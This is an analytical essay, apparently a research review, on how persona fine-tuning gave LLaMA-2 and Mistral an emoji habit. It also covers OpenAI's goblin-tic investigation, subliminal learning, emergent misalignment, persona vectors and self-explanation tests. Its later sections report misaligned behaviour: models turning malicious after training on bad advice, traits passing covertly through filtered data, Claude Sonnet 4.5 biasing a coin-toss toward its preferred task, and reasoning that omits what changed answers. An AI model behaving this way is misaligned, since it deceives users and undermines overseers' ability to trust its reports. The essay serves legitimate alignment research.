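| Neuroticism | 0.0016 | 0.0020 |

The probabilities before fine-tuning are small but not negligible. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 0.0008 is about 26 times the probability each token would have if all were equally likely. Fine-tuning raised the probability for every persona, by a factor of 1.4 to 7. Both facts support the hypothesis. But the probability rose even in the copy of LLaMA-2 fine-tuned to be conscientious, which used no emojis in the main test, so part of the increase may come from training on short, chatty opinions of any kind.

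However, these probabilities are much too low to explain the habit. If the extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 gave the emoji a probability of 0.0029 at every token, about 11% of its 40-token answers would contain it. Yet 99.5% of the copy's answers had an emoji. Other emojis would explain some of the difference, but the copy probably gives emojis a far higher probability at certain points in its own answers, such as the end of a cheerful sentence. Measuring the probability at those points, before and after fine-tuning, would be more informative.

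The probabilities also predict emoji use in only one of the two models. For LLaMA-2, the five personas rank in nearly the same order by probability as by actual emoji use (a rank correlation of 0.9). For Mistral, the correlation is −0.1, and the extraverted copy had by far the highest probability but came fourth in use. These probabilities cover only one emoji after one message, so they are weak evidence about either model.

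### Emojis in the untuned models

The original models used no emojis on the test questions, but those questions asked for opinions about actors and cities. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) told untuned chat models to reply as a supportive peer to 120 Reddit posts about more personal matters, such as anxiety, parenting and trouble at work. LLaMA-2-13B-chat, a larger version of the model in the emoji study, used emojis frequently. It also used many more exclamation marks than the other models, and words like "hey" and "totally". Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo used no emojis.

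If the smaller LLaMA-2 behaves like the larger one, it already used emojis before persona tuning, but only in warm, informal conversation. Persona tuning may have done little more than extend that conversational manner to questions about rugby teams. That would fit the high emoji rate in the extraverted copy, whose training answers were the most effusive.

Rewards during preference tuning could have helped create the original emoji habit. Lee and colleagues looked for features that predicted how empathic people found a reply. Emojis had most of the largest positive weights, although only the broken heart was statistically significant. If Meta's raters had similar tastes, preference tuning would have made emojis more common.

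Mistral is harder to explain this way. It used no emojis even when comforting strangers, yet its open persona used them in 92.5% of answers. But Lee and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, where they nearly always pick the most probable token, so a tendency as weak as 0.0009 wouldn't have shown up. Amplification therefore remains possible for Mistral, but it would have had to start from a much weaker habit.

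### Had LLaMA-3 never learned emojis?

LLaMA-3 used no emojis before or after persona tuning. Jain and colleagues first say that the model either never learned to use emojis or lost the tendency during Meta's own tuning. Later, when discussing limitations, they treat the tendency as absent from the pretrained model and conclude that persona fine-tuning can amplify existing tendencies but not create new ones.

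It is very unlikely that LLaMA-3 had never learned emojis. Meta's researchers found too many of them in the data for its later training, and they describe this as a problem for data cleaning. Cleaning would make emojis rarer in the finished model without removing what it had learned about them. (Their paper mainly describes version 3.1, so the slightly older model in the emoji study may have had different data.)

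More direct evidence comes from Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, who got LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the same model, to write in an emoji style without training it. They found a direction r for each style, scaled to length 1, much as one finds a persona vector, by running 10,000 instructions with and without a prompt that asked for the style. They then edited the model's weights to strengthen that direction:

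W′ = W + αrrᵀW

Here W is a table of weights whose output feeds into the hidden state, rrᵀ picks out the part of that output that lies along r, and α sets how much of it to add. With the directions for emojis and poetry combined, GPT-4 rated 92% of the answers as having the requested style. That figure is for the mixture, so it doesn't show how many emojis the model used. But the edit added no examples of emojis, so the model must already have been able to produce them.

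LLaMA-3's zero emoji rate therefore shows only that persona training didn't lead it to use emojis on those questions. Jain and colleagues don't report LLaMA-3's probability of producing an emoji, so it's unclear whether training left that probability unchanged or raised it from an extremely low level. Their claim that fine-tuning can't create a habit may still be true, but LLaMA-3's result is not good evidence for it.

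### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is about a similar habit in the company's own models. It describes how ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, and how staff found out why. Unlike outside researchers, they could examine the model's conversations, rewards and training data.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, so OpenAI first checked how often it used certain verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked for the word to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. These figures confirmed a real change and roughly when it began, but not what caused it. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

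When GPT-5.4 began mentioning creatures much more often than earlier models, OpenAI staff looked at where the mentions appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to undercut pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made the mentions nearly 80 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that the goblins would have been spread more evenly if the model were simply following an internet fashion. The instructions explained some of the whimsy, but the published part of them doesn't mention creatures.

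OpenAI next examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the compared answers were to the same task, the difference can't be explained by the words appearing in easier tasks. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the words, though, because answers that contain them may also be more playful in other ways.

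The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary responses. Staff therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instructions started lower. If mentions tripled with the instructions, for example, they roughly tripled without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

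Staff searched the examples used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5 and found many that contained goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This suggested a feedback loop in which the reward makes creatures more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become training examples, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5's behaviour fits this account, because it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

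OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bars Codex from talking about the listed creatures, or any other animal, unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

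The case is convincing because the conversations, scores, training history and data all support the same conclusion. However, it doesn't include a repeat of the training with only the Nerdy reward removed. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI retired the personality, but that removed the instructions from a finished model, so it didn't test the reward's effect during training.

This loop can't have produced the emojis during the study by Jain and colleagues, who used no reward and never trained a model on its own answers. It could have operated earlier, while Meta was tuning its chat models. The goblin case also shows how easily a narrow search can mislead. Someone who had read only the Nerdy instructions would have found no mention of goblins, and might well have concluded that the model had chosen them to seem nerdy.

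### Methods for finding a source

A string search, like the one OpenAI ran on its fine-tuning data, shows whether certain characters occur in a dataset and how often. It works well for emojis, since each has its own code. But a search for emojis alone would miss smileys typed as punctuation, and a model might learn from those too. A search also cannot show whether the text it finds affected the model.

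Searching pretraining data is harder because there is so much of it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about four and a half seconds. It uses a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, the program looks up where that piece would fall in the list and checks the entries on either side. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, and shows documents containing them.

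The tool needs the complete training data, so it works for the open Olmo models but not for LLaMA-2 or Mistral. It also finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks the matches into short fragments that many documents share. For longer pieces of code, the true source then no longer ranks first. Liu and colleagues warn that even an exact match doesn't show that a document caused the output. A match for an emoji would mean very little, because a smiling face after "I love it!" must occur on a huge number of web pages.

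Influence functions try to estimate the effect itself. They ask how the model's behaviour would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. Let f be the log probability of the behaviour, L(z) the model's error in predicting document z, and H a table that describes how the slope of the total training error changes as the weights change. Then

influence of z ≈ −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

where ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight in the model. The part −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would move if z counted for more, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in the behaviour. A document with a large positive influence makes the behaviour more likely, even if it shares no words with it.

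For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Checking every document is also impractical, so *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used a sample of 5 million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that its estimates are for pretrained models, so they indicate which texts made the model able to give a response, not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another. Applied to LLaMA-2, the method might identify web pages from which the model learned to follow cheerful sentences with smiling faces, but it wouldn't explain why the extraverted copy did so almost every time.

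The most direct test is to remove the suspected data, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Repeating a pretraining run usually takes far too much compute, but persona fine-tuning takes little. A researcher could delete the exclamation marks from the 800 extraverted answers and retrain LLaMA-2 with the same 400 small adjustments. If the emojis disappeared, the exclamation marks would have been necessary to produce them.

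A researcher could test the earlier stages with Olmo 3, whose training data are open. They would remove emojis from the data used after pretraining, repeat the chat tuning, and give both this version and the ordinary one the same extraverted persona. If only the ordinary version began to use emojis, chat tuning would be the likely source. If both did, other training data must have been enough, though the chat data might still have contributed, because removing one source has little visible effect when another produces the same behaviour.

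### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, trains on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat".

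Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student trained with LoRA at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they adjusted all of the student's weights.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this. The best learning rate depends on the rank, and once they tuned it separately for each rank, the effect weakened as the rank rose, with no peak at intermediate ranks. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights strengthened the effect, as did more training data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced the effect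 in a small model while training all the weights. LoRA evidently isn't necessary, though it helps. The emoji study used a form of LoRA.

The effect can also depend heavily on the prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9% under the model's default prompt. Jain and colleagues tested their models on questions in the same form as the training questions, so it would be worth checking whether the emojis also appear in other kinds of conversation.

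Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for traits to transfer. If they start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can also make it more like the teacher in other ways. Several later results fit this conclusion. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base model from the teacher's did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

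Tang and colleagues found that transfer can occur without a shared base, but is far weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

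The teacher's preference slightly changed how often it wrote each number, and these frequencies carried part of the hidden signal. New lists that copied only the frequencies still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in one family of models, and 5% to 36% in another. A simple count of the numbers could reveal a difference that a person reading them, or a search for the animal's name, would miss.

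In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues gave teacher models a preference by training them on documents that mentioned it, then removed the statements about that preference from more and more of the documents. The transfer to students shrank steadily and became negligible once all the statements were gone. The researchers had therefore traced a student's preference to particular sentences that the student was never trained on.

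Subliminal learning of this kind is an unlikely source of the emojis, because GPT-3.5 wrote the persona answers and doesn't share a base model with LLaMA-2 or Mistral. But the answers were prose, which can carry more than lists of numbers can. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the preference. The preference still passes between different families of models, apparently because faint traces of it remain in the wording. Enthusiasm was much more obvious than that in the persona answers, so they can't be ruled out as a cause of the emojis, even though they contained none.

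### From origin to purpose

If someone traced LLaMA-2's emojis to Meta's chat-tuning examples, that would explain how the habit arose, but not whether it now serves a purpose. A child may learn to say "please" by copying her parents and later say it because it gets results. Similarly, Jain and colleagues can consistently hold that the emojis came from pretraining and that the tuned models use them to express a personality. But they can't treat the lack of emojis in the persona data as evidence of intention, since a habit from an earlier stage would look the same.

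A reward for sounding nerdy favoured mentions of goblins, so the model may have learned to mention them in order to sound nerdy. But they also became more common in responses that had no nerdy character to convey, and they persisted in GPT-5.5 after the nerdy personality was gone. This suggests a habit rather than a purpose. OpenAI could have observed this behaviour without knowing about the reward.

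Knowing the source of a behaviour can still help, because it suggests how the model would act out of habit alone. If LLaMA-2 learned emojis from examples in which they follow every cheerful sentence, habit should produce them after cheerful sentences regardless of the reader. But if the examples came from people who leave emojis out when writing to an employer, even a habit could vary with the reader.

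## Why does training on one trait bring other habits with it?

The leading explanation is that a language model learns which ways of writing go together. People who write "I absolutely love it!" also tend to use emojis, so training that makes such exclamations more likely can make emojis more likely too, even if the training text contains none. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts, and points out that inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. Pretraining rewards good prediction, so a pretrained model should be sensitive to what kind of person wrote a passage.

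### A toy calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all pretraining text comes from two kinds of writer. Exuberant writers are 2% of the sources and use an emoji in 40% of their sentences. Plain writers are the other 98% and use one in 0.1%. With no clue about who is writing, the expected emoji rate is

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.009

or 0.9% of sentences.

Now suppose that the wording of the persona answers is 100 times likelier to come from an exuberant writer than from a plain one. If fine-tuning works like updating on evidence, the odds of an exuberant writer rise from 2:98 to 200:98, which is a share of 67%. The expected rate becomes

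0.67 × 0.40 + 0.33 × 0.001 ≈ 0.27

Emojis are now about thirty times as common as before, and the training data still contain none.

### The missing emojis are evidence too

That calculation accounts for the wording of the answers but not their lack of emojis. An exuberant writer produces ten sentences without an emoji only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), while a plain writer does so 99% of the time. Ten emoji-free sentences therefore cut the odds of an exuberant writer from about 2:1 to about 1:80. The expected emoji rate falls to 0.6%, lower than before training. The emoji study used 800 emoji-free answers per trait.

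Evidence from wording also accumulates. If all exuberant writers use emojis equally often, each emoji-free sentence multiplies the odds of an exuberant writer by about 0.6, so wording that favours such a writer by a factor of more than 1.7 per sentence would outweigh the lack of emojis. This calculation fails if some exuberant writers use emojis more often than others. Suppose half of them never do and the other half use one in 80% of sentences, which gives the same average. Their wording is the same, so only the emojis can distinguish them, and after ten emoji-free sentences the odds are about ten million to one in favour of the half that never uses them.

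A model that updated perfectly would therefore come to write like an exuberant person who doesn't use emojis. LLaMA-3 came close to this, taking on most of the personas well and using no emojis. LLaMA-2's extraverted copy used emojis in 199 of 200 answers, which simple co-occurrence doesn't explain.

### How emojis could survive the training

Fine-tuning may adjust a model too coarsely to separate a cheerful tone from emojis. Suppose a single adjustment doubles the probability of each of ten gushing words in an emoji-free training answer, but also raises the chance of an emoji at the end from almost zero to 27%. The words alone make the answer about 1,000 times as likely (2¹⁰), and the lower chance of ending without an emoji reduces that to about 750 times. Even if the chance of an emoji rose to 99%, the answer would still be about ten times as likely. Training would therefore favour this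 adjustment, and finer corrections would remove the emojis only later. If this happened, emojis should appear early in training and then fade.

The emojis might also come after the point where the training answers ended. Those answers were short, and fine-tuning trains the model only on the tokens they contain. If the model didn't learn to stop there, whatever it wrote next would depend on habits from earlier training, and emojis often follow a cheerful last sentence. One emoji at the end of each answer would be enough to produce LLaMA-2's figure. Comparing the positions of the emojis with the lengths of the training answers would test this explanation.

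Both explanations are untested. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on coarse adjustments. The researchers trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often the models gave it on others. Unsafe advice spread about as far when they trained all the weights as when they used LoRA, so if adjustments are too coarse, LoRA's small added tables are probably not the reason. But unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs is only loosely similar to a cheerful tone bringing emojis with it.

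### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of training that spreads to unrelated behaviour is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then tested it on 44 questions chosen to bring out misbehaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on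 wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, but training on correct answers didn't, so the subject matter wasn't responsible.

Subliminal learning from model-written training answers probably doesn't fully explain this effect, because Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. A score contains far less information than a page of text, which suggests that the broad change was easy to trigger and that the model already had some representation of it.

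The researchers looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning, and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

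Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including nasty ones. In their view, fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a nasty character because doing so makes those answers more likely, and the character's other habits become stronger too. This is much like the coarse adjustment described above, except that fine-tuning strengthens a whole character instead of a cheerful tone.

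Emergent misalignment differs from the emoji case in an important way, though. A request for code gives little occasion to recommend robbing a bank, so the absence of such remarks from the training answers was hardly evidence against a malicious author. The persona answers, however, had room for an emoji after every sentence. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that habits can spread to situations the training data didn't cover, which is easier than spreading against 800 examples to the contrary.

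Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment could be undone quickly. After 35 training steps of four examples each on secure code, only 0.1% of the model's answers were still misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. In the emoji study, the model used emojis even after 400 steps of the same size on emoji-free answers. The models and settings differ, but the comparison weakens the argument that training was too short to remove the emojis.

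### Which texts bring a character out?

If co-occurrence alone explained the effect, training a model on villains' own words should make it villainous. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* on four open models, using LoRA and 4-bit weights as the emoji study did. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions misaligned. In one model, strengthening a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned without any fine-tuning on harmful advice.

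The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features, and found many stories of villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of these documents gave misalignment rates of at most 4.6%, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents gave a rate that reached 10.4%, with fewer than a tenth of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model.

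So both the content and the form mattered, but nobody yet knows whether the form mattered because of the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing. One interpretation from Vetter and colleagues is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model has already learned to the role of the assistant. If so, the persona answers in the emoji study were well suited to producing this effect, because they were model-written replies to questions. The misalignment rates warrant some caution. They come from eight questions, each asked 30 times and scored by another language model, and critics have called this test unrealistic and sensitive to the scoring thresholds.

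### Do shifts along persona vectors predict the change?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed an automatic way to compute persona vectors that needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to unfinished models. To get a vector for "evil", they had a model continue 20 situations under five wordings of an evil character description, and did the same for a harmless character. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character, and the researchers computed the vector from the rest.

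They repeated this at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they could still change the behaviour of the finished chat model. Not every trait formed so early, and humour had barely appeared by the end. But the result fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly adjusts characters formed long before. *Personality Vector* (2025) adds that a model prompted to show a personality and one fine-tuned to show it had very similar hidden states on a questionnaire, with a cosine similarity above 0.90. (Some of that similarity must come from the two models reading the same questions.)

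Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning. They found that training data can move a model along the same vectors as a prompt does, and that this movement brings out the corresponding trait. Wang and colleagues found that the change in their toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test.

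A shift in a feature is less useful for identifying the cause of a particular habit. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature had shifted and how much misalignment it caused when strengthened. All of their candidate features had shifted a lot and looked relevant, but only about a fifth caused any misalignment.

### How far a trait spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues found a regular pattern in how unsafe advice and flattery spread between subjects. Let p be the rate of the trained behaviour on the training subject and q its rate on another subject. Then, approximately,

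Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads. For each pair of subjects, five models from four families fell close to the same line, whatever the learning rate or length of training.

Training only some layers could change the slope, β. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose 50% of a model's medical answers and 16% of its do-it-yourself answers are unsafe. If further training raised the medical figure to 84%, the do-it-yourself figure would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the rates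 on old and new subjects were nearly equal. A useful next test would be to train LLaMA-2's extraverted persona in the last three layers alone, to see whether it can have the cheerful tone with fewer emojis.

How far a habit spreads also depends on the system prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two models four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. The further a prompt moved a model from its default character before training, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The persona questions in the emoji study never named a trait, so training probably changed the default character, and the emojis should appear in other kinds of conversation too.

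These two studies looked at one habit in new settings. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on one trait changes others, which is closer to the question about the emojis. They raised 24 traits, including agreeableness, neuroticism and power-seeking, one at a time in three models, using prompts, examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured all the others each time. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the intended one.

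Correlations among human traits predicted these side effects only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32 for fine-tuning. They should have predicted them well if models had simply learned which traits go together in people. Some side effects were the opposite of what the human correlations would predict. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and more likely to help with harmful requests.

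A better predictor, at 0.58, was simply the average effect of training on all the other traits. Much of what fine-tuning changes, in other words, has little to do with the trait it is meant to teach. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back towards its base model whatever the researchers trained it on, as though any further training partly undid its training as an assistant. (Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, and their training answers never showed one trait in complete isolation.)

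Drift could help explain why every persona in the emoji study made a smiling emoji somewhat more likely, but not why LLaMA-2's emoji rates differed so much between personas.

### Side effects of steering

Changing a trait without training can also change other behaviour unexpectedly. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used prompts, fine-tuning and added vectors to give models emotions and Big Five traits, then tested them for safety and honesty. Making a model joyful left it less able to resist false claims, less careful about privacy and more biased in its preferences. Making it angry predictably increased toxic language, but also made it less likely to leak private information.

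Some of these pairings make sense in a person, since a cheerful speaker may be more trusting and an angry one less forthcoming. But as with the trait-congruent emojis, such explanations are easy to find after the fact. If the angry model had leaked more, one could have explained that by calling it reckless.

### Does training select a character?

Many of these findings fit a view set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On this view, a model learns to portray many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One can then predict a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Someone who adds security holes to code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the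 Assistant more malicious or careless.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the training prompts while keeping the responses the same. A model trained on insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it then shows obedience rather than malice. In another experiment, training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

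Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. The toxic persona feature responds to characters in pretraining text, and persona vectors form early. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions can be read as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models, so later training evidently didn't create those representations.

Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of the view, in which fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of different characters, and they also consider it somewhat too strong. The toy calculation is an example of this version, so the emojis count against it for the same reason. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide its next task, 88% of the time it wrote the result that led to a task it preferred, and 1% of the time it wrote the other result. Its base model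 wrote the two results about equally often. The message was the user's and not the Assistant's, so training had changed more than the portrayal of one character.

Hunter and colleagues call the view "directionally correct" but far from a full account. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait had noticeably different side effects, which the choice of a character doesn't explain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned for an emotion expressed it in 73.5% of its open-ended answers, but chose it only 46.7% of the time when asked to pick its current state from a list. This is also difficult for the view to explain, because a coherent character should do both. A defender could reply that fine-tuning on emotional sentences may have made the model worse at multiple-choice questions.

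The strict version suggests a test for the emojis. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same emoji-free answers, but add a note to one copy's questions saying that the display can't show emojis. The note would explain why the answers have no emojis, so their absence would no longer be evidence about the character. If training works by selecting characters, that copy should use more emojis than the other copy once the note is removed. LLaMA-3 would be a good model to try, since it has the most room for an increase.

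### Can a character have a purpose?

A model can pick up a habit that fits a trait because the two occurred together in its pretraining text, even if the habit serves no purpose. If LLaMA-2 uses emojis because exuberant writers in that text did, the emojis will suit an extraverted persona, and observers will notice, but the model would use them whether or not they told a reader anything.

A defender of the character view can reply that those writers had purposes and that a good portrayal of them includes those purposes. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which David writes a lukewarm reference for a former colleague because he wants the job himself. Continuing the story well requires some model of what David wants. Likewise, portraying an outgoing Assistant that uses emojis could require some model of what the Assistant wants.

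But characters have habits as well as purposes. Many exuberant people add a smiling face out of habit, and a model portraying such a person faithfully would do the same. Training might also change which character a model portrays without giving any character a new aim. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could give the same replies by portraying Alice, who knows about them and lies, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who answers honestly. Similarly, persona training could have switched LLaMA-2 to a writer who uses emojis to seem outgoing, or to one who ends messages with them out of habit. Only the first writer would have a reason to stop using emojis when the reader can't see them.

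## Can a model's own explanation show that it meant to do something?

Jain and colleagues based their claim that the behaviour was intentional mainly on the models' answers to questions about finished texts. They call this method in-context-learning explainability because it relies only on a prompt. They used it because two standard tools for finding which words drive a prediction didn't work with LLaMA-2.

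### The token-listing test

Jain and colleagues gave the model a question and a response, named the personality trait the response displayed, and asked the model to list the five tokens in the response that mattered most for that trait. They then counted how often each token appeared in these lists and examined the most frequent ones (50 according to the main text, 10 according to the appendix). For LLaMA-2's extraverted answers, the most frequent tokens included "love", "friends" and several emojis. They concluded that the model had used those emojis intentionally.

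The lists are better described as a measure of association. The model is given existing text and the name of the trait, so it only has to pick out the words and symbols that go with extraversion. A person could do that, and so could a model that had never written a cheerful sentence. The prompt includes no question about why the text contains an emoji, and no mention that the model wrote the text.

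Some entries in the models' token lists seem to come from the prompt rather than the answers. "Neuroticism" was the third most frequent token in LLaMA-2's lists for neurotic answers, with 18 appearances, and LLaMA-3 listed "conscientiousness" 43 times for conscientious ones. Short opinions about actors and cities are unlikely to contain those words so often, but the prompt always named the trait. LLaMA-3's most frequent token for extraversion was "I", with 130 appearances, but that count doesn't show that LLaMA-3 used the word in order to seem extraverted.

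The researchers also used the lists to confirm that persona training had worked for every trait, even agreeableness in LLaMA-2, which their own classifier had barely detected. This suggests that the test is probably too easy.

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. The models produced nothing relevant, which the researchers attributed to the models' small size. The study therefore includes no model's explanation of why it used an emoji.

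### Controls that would make the lists informative

The simplest control is to insert the emojis by hand. A researcher could take GPT-3.5's extraverted answers, which have no emojis, add a smiling face to each, and give them to the extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 with the same prompt. If the copy listed these emojis about as often as the ones it wrote itself, listing an emoji couldn't be evidence that it meant to use it.

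Another control is to name the wrong trait. For example, the researcher could say that a cheerful answer displays conscientiousness. If the model's lists recorded what it had been trying to convey, the false label should make little difference. But if the model listed the same smiling face as a mark of conscientiousness, the label would account for much of what it listed.

The researcher should also ask a different model the same question. *Looking Inward* (2024) used a similar comparison to look for self-knowledge. It trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and they did this better than other models trained on the same data. Critics have replied that a model may simply be good at predicting any model that resembles it, and it resembles itself most. For the emojis, the best comparison is therefore the original LLaMA-2, which has almost the same weights as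 the extraverted copy but didn't write the answers.

Researchers can check the lists for accuracy by calculating how much more probable each token in an answer is in the extraverted copy than in the original model, given the same preceding text. Persona training did most to produce the tokens with the largest increases. If the copy's lists matched these tokens better than the original's lists did, the copy would seem to have information about its own writing that a similar reader lacks, although that information would be about what caused the words and not about any purpose behind them.

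### Reasons that leave out the cause

One could instead ask a model why it used an emoji. It would probably give a sensible reason, such as wanting to sound friendly, but models often give sensible reasons that leave out what changed their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls stated reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the ones that produced the answer.

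A common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions the hint in its explanation. Suppose a model chooses option C for 20 of 100 questions, but for 60 when the user remarks that C looks right. The remark must have changed at least 40 answers. If only 10 of the explanations for those answers mention the remark, at least 30 omit what changed the answer.

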